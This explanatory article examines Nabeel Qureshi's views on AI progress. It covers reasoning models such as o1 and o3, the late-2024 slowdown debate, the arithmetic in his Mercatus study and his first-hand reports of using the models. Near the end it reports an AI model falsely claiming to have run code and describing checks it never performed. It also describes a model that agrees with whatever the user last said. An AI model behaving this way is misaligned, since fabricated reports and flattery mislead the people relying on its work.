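# Nabeel Qureshi on AI progress and reasoning models

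## Who Nabeel Qureshi is and what reasoning models changed

Nabeel S. Qureshi is an entrepreneur and writer who comments on progress in artificial intelligence (AI). He is not the Christian author of the same name, who died in 2017. He has argued that AI is improving fast and will probably continue to do so, and that many people underrate the models already available to them. He made these arguments in a 2024 study for the Mercatus Center, an economic policy research centre at George Mason University, and since then mostly in short posts on the social network X. In September 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first reasoning model, a new kind of AI system, and that autumn there was a public argument over whether progress had stalled. These events are the background to his later commentary.

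### Career and writings

According to his website, Qureshi was a founding employee of GoCardless, a London payments company, and its vice president of business development. At Palantir, an American firm that builds data-analysis software for governments and large companies, he led public health projects with US federal agencies and worked on machine learning in the biosciences. He was then a visiting scholar in AI at Mercatus, and as of mid-2026 he was working on a startup but had not said publicly what it does. Much of his experience is in getting large institutions to use software, which probably equips him better to judge whether a model helps with a piece of work than how a laboratory trained it.

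Qureshi's long essays are mostly about subjects other than AI. His newsletter archive goes back to 2019 and covers selling, Karl Popper, chess puzzles, video games and productivity advice. The closest it comes to AI is a May 2023 note introducing an essay on "moral AI" that he wrote for WIRED. His best-known recent piece, *Reflections on Palantir* (Qureshi, 2024), looks back on eight years at that company. Many people will have come across it through Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, whose post *Reflections on Palantir* (2024) reprinted a passage from it. The passage is about company culture and makes no forecast, but it names OpenAI and Anthropic as the firms that now best combine intellectual ambition with fierce competitiveness.

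Qureshi's writing on AI progress consists of one long text and many short posts on X, which seldom have room for evidence. A reader may learn that a model impressed him without seeing what he asked it, what it answered, or how another model would have handled the same request. Other writers quote some of these posts, sometimes without the date. Dates matter more here than in most subjects because "the current models" meant something different in August 2024 than in January 2025. The short form seems to be a choice, since one of his essays, *The Serendipity Machine*, consists of notes on how to use Twitter (now X).

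### How a reasoning model works

A chatbot such as the GPT-4 of 2023 runs on a language model, a network trained on a vast quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a reply one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. If the reply opens with the answer, the model has to work it out in the computation for a token or two. Users partly got around this limit by telling the model to "think step by step". It then wrote out intermediate results before the answer, and these became part of the text from which it predicted the rest. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison describes o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as a specialised extension of this trick, which goes back to a paper from May 2022.

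Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5, but not both. A quick answer might well be 47, which is correct for the more common textbook question, where multiples of both count. The problem is easy in steps. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. That total counts six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) twice, and the question excludes them, so we subtract 12 and get 41. The method also works from 1 to 15, where it gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 and the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12.

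A reasoning model produces this kind of working unprompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training only in outline, as large-scale reinforcement learning applied to the model's "chain of thought", its written intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In its simplest form, the model attempts the problem above many times, a program compares each final number with 41, and the model is adjusted to make the chains that ended in 41 more probable and the rest less so. Nobody has to grade the steps, because trying a rule on a small case or dropping a failed approach becomes more common if chains that include it reach the right answer more often. The method needs problems whose answers a machine can check. Mathematics and programming have many such problems, but essay writing has no answer key.

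All this working takes inference-time compute, the calculation a model does while answering a question rather than during training. OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 papers of AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, solved 12% of the questions. The new model, o1, solved 74% with a single attempt at each, 83% when the testers took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The jump from 12% to 74% reflects both o1's new training and its longer answers, while the gains beyond 74% come from running the same model more. OpenAI plotted accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of a given size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

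It was unclear at the time how far this could go. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor note that the compute axis on OpenAI's chart had no numbers. Outside researchers who tried to reconstruct it estimated the cutoff at about 2,000 tokens, and found that o1 did not continue for longer when they asked it to.

The gains were also uneven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the physics score rose from 59.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1, but the biology score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. When OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers, they strongly preferred the early version of o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Narayanan and colleagues report a similar pattern in exams, with large improvements in mathematics and physics and almost none in English. Two people who tried the model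 on different tasks could therefore reasonably disagree about whether anything had changed. First-hand reports, including Qureshi's accounts of particular models, may depend on which tasks the writer tried. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed a summary instead, so users could not inspect the steps that led to an answer.

### The releases of o1 and o3

OpenAI released the early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 became generally available on 5 December, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained*. OpenAI introduced a more expensive subscription the same day, as Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*. It cost $200 a month and included "o1 pro mode", which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes as o1 with more compute behind each answer. OpenAI advertised the mode mainly for its reliability, and in its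 tests counted a question as solved only if the model got it right four times out of four. A model with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet that standard only about 41% of the time.

On 20 December OpenAI announced its next model, o3 (there was no o2). *o3, Oh My*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, collects the scores OpenAI staff gave out and the first reactions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested o3 on them itself and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The table compares the scores with earlier ones.

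| Benchmark | What it tests | o3 as announced | Earlier mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions | 87.7% | 78% (o1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in open-source software | 71.7% | 4.4% (best score a year before) |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming, as a rating | 2,727 | 1,673 (o1) |
| ARC-AGI | Finding the rule behind a grid puzzle | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute | 5% (GPT-4o) |
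| FrontierMath | Unpublished problems, from olympiad to research level | 25.2% | About 2% |

The Codeforces rating would have placed o3 around 175th among human competitors. The FrontierMath result surprised even people at Epoch AI, the research group that built and ran the benchmark. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu had put his median forecast for a score of 25% at the end of 2025, a year after the announcement. According to thezvi, Besiroglu said on 21 December, the day after the announcement, that Epoch AI was developing a fourth tier of problems, harder than any in the existing set. The figures in the table are now historical, and OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT.

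ARC-AGI drew the most argument. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new case. François Chollet, ARC-AGI's creator, called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. He also said o3 was not AGI (artificial general intelligence), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In his view, AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He expected o3 to score under 30% on the next version of the test and a smart person to score over 95%.

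The scores were also expensive. ARC Prize later estimated that the lower score cost about $27 of computing per puzzle and the higher one about $4,560, compared with roughly $5 to pay a person. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, said this raised serious questions about the announcement. Rythm Garg of OpenAI replied that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of the training data and that the team had done no special tuning for the test. Mike Bober-Irizar observed that language models fail more often as the grids get larger, while people do not, so part of o3's jump may come from handling long inputs reliably rather than from better reasoning.

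These objections make the ARC-AGI score weaker evidence on its own. They have little effect on the other results in the table, and the least on FrontierMath, because its problems were unpublished.

The December figures, however, describe a model that customers never used. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this version was different from the one tested. In its release notes, OpenAI (2025) said that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. It had also used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to search the web or run code while working on a problem. Outside experts who evaluated the released o3 on difficult real-world tasks found 20% fewer major errors than with o1, a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the benchmark table.

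### The dispute over a slowdown in late 2024

OpenAI announced o3 during a dispute over whether AI progress was slowing. For several years AI companies had relied on "scaling", which means making the model, the data and the compute bigger to improve performance by a predictable amount. In November 2024 three news organisations reported that scaling was yielding smaller improvements. According to the Bloomberg story, quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had finished a first round of training in September and fallen short of the company's hopes, notably on coding questions unlike those in its training. On 26 November Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of exponential growth might be coming to an end. Marcus told TIME, in *Is AI progress slowing down*, that the field had "hit a wall",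 and added, "Now it seems like we are stuck."

Industry leaders mostly denied it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had heard such arguments at every stage of scaling and had watched them fail. In December the industry analysts Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) dismissed the pessimists as part-time prognosticators in *Scaling Laws*. Almost everyone in the exchange had a stake in it. Altman and Amodei needed investors to believe in continued progress, while Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who now said that gains from bigger models had levelled off, had just founded a company with far less computing power than its rivals.

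Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3 and used around 100 times the compute. Only 19 months had passed since GPT-4, and another hundredfold increase would take up to a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster contained. By that reckoning, a great leap was not yet due in November 2024, so its absence was not evidence of a stall.

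The dispute conflated the claim that ever larger training runs were bringing smaller returns with the claim that models had stopped getting much better. The first could be true even if the second was false. Nat McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3 to more reinforcement learning, so its scores are little evidence either way on the first claim, and the reports about Orion may have been accurate. The scores are strong evidence against the second claim, which proved false on these benchmarks within weeks of Marcus's remark.

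It is harder to judge how fast progress was now moving. Jason Wei of OpenAI said that only three months separated o1 from o3. But thezvi put the real gap at four or five months, because OpenAI had finished safety testing before it showed o1 and had barely begun when it showed o3. He added that part of the improvement came from spending over $1,000 on a task, a step nobody can repeat many times.

Two days before the o3 announcement, Narayanan and colleagues had taken a position between the camps. They thought it premature to declare the end of scaling, and expected quick but uneven gains from inference-time compute. On their own benchmark, which asks an AI agent to reproduce the computer code behind research papers, the best agent using the small reasoning model o1-mini scored 24%, against 38% for one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from Anthropic. They attributed this weakness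 to the fact that nobody had yet trained reasoning models with feedback from tools, and thought it would be fairly easy to fix. The April version of o3 had this training. They also argued that, whatever models score, companies take years to build products around a new capability, and people take even longer to adopt them.

Few people outside the field followed any of this. In Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that most big news sites did not mention o3, and that several leading papers carried headlines suggesting a slowdown the day after the announcement. Lovely now withdrew his June 2024 prediction that the next generation of models would disappoint. He argued that the coverage did not match the progress because the improvement had moved into graduate-level science and programming, where ordinary chatbot users never look.

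## The argument from trends in computing power, data and algorithms

Qureshi (2024) had made his own case for continued progress in July, four months before the reports of a slowdown, in *Compounding Intelligence*, a Mercatus study for non-technical readers. Its main claim is that AI improves because a few inputs grow at fairly steady rates, so anyone who knows the rates can predict roughly where AI is going.

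### The comparison with Moore's law

The study opens with a 2009 prediction by the computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that AI would match human capabilities between 2025 and 2028. In Qureshi's reading, Legg treated intelligence as a function of compute and assumed compute would grow in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

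Qureshi expects AI progress to resemble Moore's law, with new sources of improvement replacing those that run down. Until about 2005, engineers kept the law going mostly by shrinking transistors. As that approached its physical limits, manufacturers kept it going with other changes, such as larger chips, even though many people had concluded that the law was finished. Qureshi expected new materials to extend it by another decade. The industry also treated the law as a target, which helped to make it true.

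The analogy is suggestive, but Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and many other exponential trends did not. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so it can't be counted as transistors can. Even Legg's dates depend on how AGI is defined. Qureshi's glossary defines it as matching or exceeding people "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines it as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives that a 25% chance by 2027.

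Qureshi names four drivers of progress in AI: data, compute, algorithmic efficiency (learning more from the same examples) and "other innovations". His examples of other innovations are the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and training on people's ratings of a model's answers. He regards data and compute as the most predictable of the four; inventions have no growth rate to plot.

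### What three years of growth would bring

Qureshi writes that compute doubles every 9 to 10 months and that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months. For the second figure, he cites a 2021 paper on the carbon emissions of training. This is probably a footnote error, since the previous note cites a 2024 paper called *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*.

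At these rates, compute would double 3.6 to 4 times in three years, growing by a factor of 12 to 16. The compute required would halve 4.5 times, so each unit would accomplish about 23 times as much. Together, these trends would give a developer in mid-2027 the equivalent of 270 to 360 times the compute of mid-2024.

Benchmark scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the 300-fold increase does not make the models 300 times as able. A more useful comparison is with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when compute increased a hundredfold over 33 months. At Qureshi's rate, efficiency would have improved about 17-fold in that time, for a combined increase of about 1,700-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the three years from mid-2024 would therefore cover roughly three-quarters of the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is a large step, but we cannot tell from the arithmetic which tasks it would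 make possible.

The three-year total also changes a good deal with the assumed rates. If the efficiency halving takes 12 months rather than eight, the total falls to between 97 and 128. A discussion on Astral Codex Ten of an earlier compute-based forecast likewise concluded that one badly estimated parameter can ruin the whole project.

Moore's law explains little of this growth in compute. Doubling every two years gives less than a threefold increase in three years, and the rest has to come mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer, so the trend depends on money. By Qureshi's rough figures, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cost $10 million, while GPT-4 had 1.75 trillion and cost $100 million. He thinks it plausible to imagine training runs costing anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion. He notes that the Manhattan Project peaked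 at 0.4% of US GDP, and he puts an equivalent AI run at $1.3 trillion. That figure looks like an arithmetic mistake, because 0.4% of an economy of about $29 trillion is about $115 billion, which is a little over 1,000 times the cost of GPT-4 rather than 13,000 times. He adds that efficiency gains may make a trillion-dollar run unnecessary.

Measuring what models can do is a better guide to the pace of progress than multiplying together the growth in inputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) lists METR's February 2026 figures, which put GPT-5.2 at 6.6 hours and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on the same day as Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 6.5 hours, no better than its predecessor.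 Newer models have since overtaken all three. In *AI 155*, published that February in his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the doubling time was getting shorter and that METR was starting to need a better set of tasks. The shortage of hard tasks is a reason for caution about this acceleration, because the estimates are least reliable for the strongest models.

### The limits Qureshi concedes

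Qureshi expects energy and construction to slow AI progress. Larger training runs need data centres of unprecedented size and the electricity to power them, and AI can do little to speed up that work.

His figures on data support the argument less well. He cites an estimate that the world's stock of high-quality text is about 9 trillion words and grows by 4 to 5% a year. At that rate the stock grows by 12 to 16% in three years, while compute grows by a factor of 12 to 16. GPT-4 had already trained on 13 trillion tokens, which at the usual three-quarters of a word per token is slightly more than the entire stock. Qureshi also reports rough estimates that true human-level AI needs 100,000 to a million times more data, and thinks that untapped sources such as recordings and private documents might supply 10 to 100 times more. By these estimates, there would still be too little data by a factor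 of at least 1,000. He hopes that synthetic data, which machines generate for training, will fill part of the gap, but doubts that it could lead to superhuman AI by itself.

Qureshi thinks the biggest unknown is how much AI will speed up AI research, if at all. He had no good estimate in 2024. Since then, Anthropic has reported that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. *RSI Is the New AGI*, which covers the report, also cites an eightfold rise in code output per person. Dean Ball, whom Qureshi thanks for comments on the study, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading American labs had begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering. Code is only one part of research, though, so progress need not increase as much as code output.

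Two of the researchers Qureshi cites on this question, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, are much more sceptical. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, they put AGI about three decades away. Besiroglu said that the term "intelligence explosion" is as unhelpful as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because much more than raw power changed in that period. He has previously underestimated the pace of AI progress, in his forecast for FrontierMath.

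Qureshi also leaves open whether language models will stop near human level, because they learn from human writing, or go past it and approach superintelligence within 10 to 15 years. Early in the study he writes that future capabilities "can be extrapolated with a surprising degree of accuracy". Later he doubts that even the language models of the late 2020s will make leaps like Einstein's, and says the chances of superhuman AI by the end of the decade may be low. Part of his evidence is that models did badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but o3 made its breakthrough on them five months later, so on this point Qureshi too underestimated the technology.

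### Whether he foresaw inference-time compute

Qureshi only partly anticipates reasoning models in the study, which came out two months before o1-preview. He describes inference as a running cost, not as a way to get better answers. He comes closest to that idea in a passage on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which found a famous move by calculating the consequences of its options. He writes that language models did not yet search this way but that most researchers expected search to be a key part of a future AGI, and he mentions OpenAI's rumoured Q* project as an attempt at it. He does not include search among his four drivers or estimate what it might add.

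Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had been more specific a month earlier. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027, also by extrapolating from compute and algorithms. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes a passage in which Aschenbrenner imagines a model spending millions of tokens on a hard problem. If it could work for the equivalent of months rather than minutes, he wrote, the result would be "an insane jump in capability". According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner inferred this from AlphaGo research on the trade-off between compute used in training and compute used when running the model, so a careful reader of the field could have found the idea in mid-2024.

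o1 and o3 fit the looser part of Qureshi's method well. As returns from bigger training runs were reportedly shrinking, a different technique produced large gains, much as larger chips had taken over from smaller transistors. But the technique came from "other innovations", the driver without a growth rate, and nobody could have read its arrival off the curves for data and training compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, likewise treats reasoning as a separate foundation from scaled pre-training (the initial training on vast amounts of text), which he expected to hit diminishing returns in 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. There is also a weakness in the loose version. Any new technique can count as the expected successor, and no date is set by which one must appear, so it is hard to say what would have proved Qureshi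 wrong.

The new models support the view that compute drives progress, since they used more of it both in training and in answering. They also show progress on data of a kind Qureshi had hoped for. He had asked whether the method of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned from games against itself, would work for text, since generated text has to be true. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in mathematics and programming by using problems whose answers can be checked.

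### His forecasts two years later

Qureshi expected closed models to pull ahead of open ones, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. He thought only the largest companies could afford the next generation. He allowed for one exception, if a large technology company gave its best weights away. At the end of 2026, closed models are still ahead, but by months. In the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models. Qureshi did predict that open models would imitate closed ones and reach some fraction of their performance, but he seems to have underestimated that fraction.

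His forecast of falling prices has been more accurate. In 2024 he cited Mixtral 8x7b, an open model priced at 50 cents per million tokens, a hundredth of the price a year earlier. He does not name the earlier model, and the two may differ in ability. Still, the pattern has continued. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Sonnet 5 as close to the larger Opus 4.8 in performance "but at lower prices". The very best systems can nonetheless be expensive to use, as o3 was at thousands of dollars per puzzle.

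He also predicted that a graduate student with an ordinary university cluster would eventually be able to train human-level AI. "Eventually" makes this hard to test, but his own rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose a university lab can spend $100,000 on a training run, a thousandth of what GPT-4 cost. Training a GPT-4-level model for that amount would become possible after about ten halvings, or 80 months after the study's publication, in early 2031. If the price of computing also halves every two years, the date moves up to mid-2029. A human-level model would take longer, by an amount that depends on how much more compute it needs.

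Qureshi concludes from these trends that attempts to curb AI would be futile, because chips would keep getting faster, open models would keep improving, and China would continue regardless. But he calls it "eminently reasonable" to require developers to disclose large training runs and data centres to identify their customers.

The study's own figures can be used to argue that slowing AI is not futile. Qureshi reports that Nvidia holds 80% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes 90% of chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. A supply chain that narrow gives governments something to control. If most of the growth in compute comes from spending, a government can also slow that growth by limiting what companies build. Guggenheim (July 2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on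 data centres was going mainstream among House Democrats. Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) for enforcing export controls on chips and preparing the diplomacy that a slowdown would need. A commenter on the piece thinks that a ban or pause on AI improving itself could delay AGI for a significant time. Even a temporary delay would count as success for people who want time for safety research.

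People disagree about how well the controls work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 both that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better and that China has abundant compute for training a frontier model. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* points out that these cannot both be true. Qureshi's argument shows that restraint in one country would not fully contain AI development, but restraint might still achieve something. A delay of several years would matter a great deal if his dates are even roughly right.

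### Scoring Aschenbrenner's predictions

Qureshi seems to have returned to forecasting in a post of 9 February 2026, in which he had Claude Opus score Aschenbrenner's predictions. This report relies on a second-hand account of the post in *Nabeel S. Qureshi (@nabeelqu)*, an unsigned profile that appears to be machine-written and lists a job at Anthropic that his own account of his career does not mention. The profile quotes a description of the predictions as "hyper aggressive and hyperbolic and arguably we outpaced them", but does not give the scores or the instructions to the model. Without those, the exercise is weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on which claims the model picked and how it interpreted the vague ones.

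Others have done the same thing more openly. For *How Did Leopold Do* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence up to March 2026, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. The clearest miss was revenue, which Aschenbrenner had predicted would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The best figure so far was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard that shares the essay's title, finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models would fade, so Aschenbrenner and Qureshi made much the same mistake. Three out of eight on track is respectable for such bold forecasts, but it hardly shows that progress has been faster than Aschenbrenner predicted.

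### Talent and resources

According to the same profile, Qureshi wrote in a post on 3 April 2026 that, for anyone who takes AGI seriously, talent "in the limit" matters less to a company's success. What remains is "hard power": access to the best models, compute, data and land. He added that companies still need the best people to reach a good starting position, which is why they pay those people so much.

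So far, resources alone have not been enough. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Google as rich in chips, data and talent, yet cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred its Gemini model for coding. Latent Space reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have been getting useful work from less than 10% of its chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 60 to 70% for the best operators. At those rates, good engineering has the same effect as six or seven times as much hardware.

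A claim about the limit could still be true, since AI may come to do that engineering too. A company with better models could then use its chips better and train even better models, and a rival could not catch up by hiring. But this argument assumes that AI can replace the best researchers, which is the part of the forecast still in question.

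## His reports of using the models

Qureshi relies on his own use to judge whether a particular model will read a contract well or classify a year of bank transactions, since a compute curve can't show that. Little of what he wrote about o1, o1 pro or o3 at their release can be traced, and *o1 Turns Pro*, Mowshowitz's long round-up of users' reactions in December 2024, does not quote him. The traceable record starts a month later, with a complaint about something AI was not yet doing for him.

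### The missing email drafts

In January 2025 Qureshi asked why big companies were so slow to ship obvious features. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #99*, he wrote that models had been able to write plausible email replies for at least 24 months, yet when he opened Outlook or Gmail he found no drafts waiting for his review. He used no AI features in the products he had relied on before ChatGPT. People still typed out three free meeting slots by hand, which he thought a language model could trivially do for them. He added that if even technology companies adjusted this slowly, other sectors would take much longer.

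A reader posting as Cyberpunk Plato offered two explanations. The computation needed to draft a reply to every email adds up, so it makes more sense to wait until the user asks for one. A company that builds the feature into business software may also be liable for its mistakes, because the average user does not understand its limitations. Qureshi replied that this "seems plausibly it".

The cost explanation works better for free accounts than for paid ones. Mowshowitz's *AI #102* gives Google's price for its small Gemini 2.0 Flash model as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Suppose a user gets 40 emails a day that need an answer, and the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for each. That costs about 1.1 cents a day, or 34 cents a month. A paying subscriber would hardly notice it, but for a billion free users the bill would be around $4 billion a year. Liability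 is also a weak objection to drafts that a person reads before sending, though a much stronger one to mail sent automatically.

Mowshowitz thought the problem was quality. He called the AI features in such products so far "universally terrible and useless", and said that by the time he had told the AI what to write, he might as well have written it himself. He predicted that scheduling, at least, would change during 2025, with Gmail offering a button or short command that would at minimum draft the email, and probably handle the whole exchange and create the calendar event. If no such useful features appeared by the end of the year, he wrote, people would want to rethink.

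The modest version of the prediction came true. In October 2025 Google added a "Help me schedule" button to Gmail, which proposes times from the user's calendar and creates the event once the other person picks one. In January 2026 it announced one-click suggested replies that draw on the earlier conversation. These replies are closer to the inbox full of finished drafts that Qureshi had asked for, though each is still only a suggestion under a single message.

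His complaint is good evidence about adoption, since anyone could check it against their own inbox. It is weaker evidence that the models of the time could have answered his email, because he did not describe letting one try with a week of it.

### The tools he used in 2025

Qureshi was more specific in *How Palantir built the ultimate founder factory*, an 11 May 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, a programme about building technology products. He said he used language models every day. For software he liked Claude Code, which runs in a terminal and works directly on the computer's files. He had complaints about it that he did not specify, but he found it addictive and said it made complicated changes to a codebase "quite well". He dictated long prompts with a transcription app, Wispr Flow, which he said rarely made mistakes, even on speech he thought difficult. He had spent the previous week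 testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and called it an excellent model, though he did not always love its interface.

His most concrete example was from doing his taxes, when he quickly produced a script to classify a batch of transactions using the data attached to each one. The job was small and its result was visible, so there is no reason to doubt that the script worked. He did not say how many transactions it misclassified, or whether he checked.

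At Palantir he had been a forward-deployed engineer, working at customers' sites and building software around their problems. He said the cost of this kind of work had fallen by "maybe five to 10x". Lenny's Newsletter, in its notes on the episode, says that AI tools let less technical staff deliver custom work, which makes this work viable on contracts of $250,000 instead of $5 million. That is a twentyfold difference, while a tenfold fall in cost would only bring $5 million down to $500,000. Smaller projects or thinner margins may explain the remaining gap. These are an experienced practitioner's estimates, and he didn't compare similar projects done with and without the tools.

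### Comparing Claude and GPT in early 2026

By March 2026 Qureshi was choosing between models according to the question. His remarks from this period again come from the unsigned profile *Nabeel S. Qureshi (@nabeelqu)*, which may not quote him exactly. On 4 March he wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had become his "daily driver" because it was fast and good enough. He said its biggest flaw was "shallowness in search and credulity". To illustrate the credulity, he described a typical conversation in which he suggests something and Opus agrees, then he mentions good reasons to think the opposite and Opus agrees with that too.

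He preferred GPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive option, when the precise answer really mattered, partly because the model was "slightly disagreeable". Four days later he called GPT a much better legal analyst than Claude. He trusted its answers more and thought it made fewer mistakes overall, though he was still testing it and found Claude more "delightful". He was probably using GPT-5.4, which he named in another post that day.

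The complaint about search is compatible with the model's strong benchmark results. Dubach, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model led the field on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. But its questions are obviously hard to look up and have definite answers. A model can do well on them and still stop too early when an ordinary question looks easy, or rely on the first page it finds. Mowshowitz divided his work between models in a similar way. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, he made the next version of Claude his main model for coding and other interesting work, and kept GPT-5.4 for web searches. Two heavy users who agree are better evidence than one, although these two move in the same circles and read many of the same posts.

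On 2 April Qureshi made his strongest claim for a product. He wrote that he worked with enterprise customers and that "Claude Cowork is oneshotting all of them right now". Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. A user sets a goal and chooses which files and tools it may use, and Anthropic says in *Claude Cowork* that it "completes multi-step tasks from start to finish". In programmers' slang, to one-shot a task is to get it right at the first attempt, which is the natural reading here. But "them" refers to the customers, and to one-shot a person is to win them over at once, so he may have been describing how the product sells as much as how well it works.

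An operations manager at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, gave a more qualified account of Cowork and similar tools in an interview summarised in Asplund's *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*. According to the summary, the agents had become good enough for production use, but their reliability fell sharply once a task involved more than four or five connected systems. The manager is anonymous and the summary is AI-written, so this does not refute Qureshi, but it is a reason to ask how many systems his customers' tasks involved, which he did not say.

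### What one user's experience can establish

A first-hand report can establish that a model did something at least once, which matters when people dispute whether models can do it at all. It can also include differences that don't show up in a benchmark score, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user said last. In *o1 Turns Pro*, Mowshowitz argues that for practical purposes there is no substitute for trying a model, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon gives the same advice.

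An error rate is much harder to estimate from such a report. Riley Goodside, an experienced tester of language models, said that things that worked half the time on o1 seemed to work 90% of the time on o1 pro, the more expensive mode. At those rates, a single success is only 1.8 times as likely with o1 pro, so it is weak evidence of which rate a model has. Ten successes in a row would be very strong evidence, because the chance is 35% at the higher rate and 0.1% at the lower. Qureshi seldom states the number of attempts in his posts.

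Qureshi's good experience with legal questions could also depend on which questions he asks. Tyler Cowen, an economist who worked alongside Qureshi at Mercatus, said of OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, that "it does not seem to make errors", but many other users found plenty. In *AI #102*, Mowshowitz wondered whether the difference came from Cowen's topics, his prompting or luck. He noted that Cowen reads very fast and prefers formal sources, which suits a tool that writes long reports and could not open Reddit or Substack. Mowshowitz thought this would explain why Cowen liked the tool, but not why he saw so few mistakes, since someone who knows so many facts ought to catch more of them.

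Systematic testing can find faults that a satisfied user would miss. Mowshowitz's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* quotes a user who found o3 brilliant about 75% of the time and "lying" the other 25%. The research group Transluce generated more than 1,000 conversations with an early version of o3 that had no tool for running code. In 71 of them, the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop. When one tester asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number divisible by 3 and then described the checks it had supposedly performed. Transluce was looking for strange behaviour, so its count doesn't measure how often o3 makes errors in everyday use, but other people can repeat the test.

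Users are also poor judges of how much time they save. METR tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

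The slowdown may not apply to Qureshi. These developers knew their code intimately and used the tools of early 2025, whereas his tax script was a small new program with no old code for the model to misinterpret. The misjudgement is more relevant, because the developers misjudged their own speed right after doing the work. In February 2026, METR reported that many developers were avoiding its follow-up study, or holding back some of their tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. The new data leaned towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, since the missing tasks were probably those where AI would have helped most.

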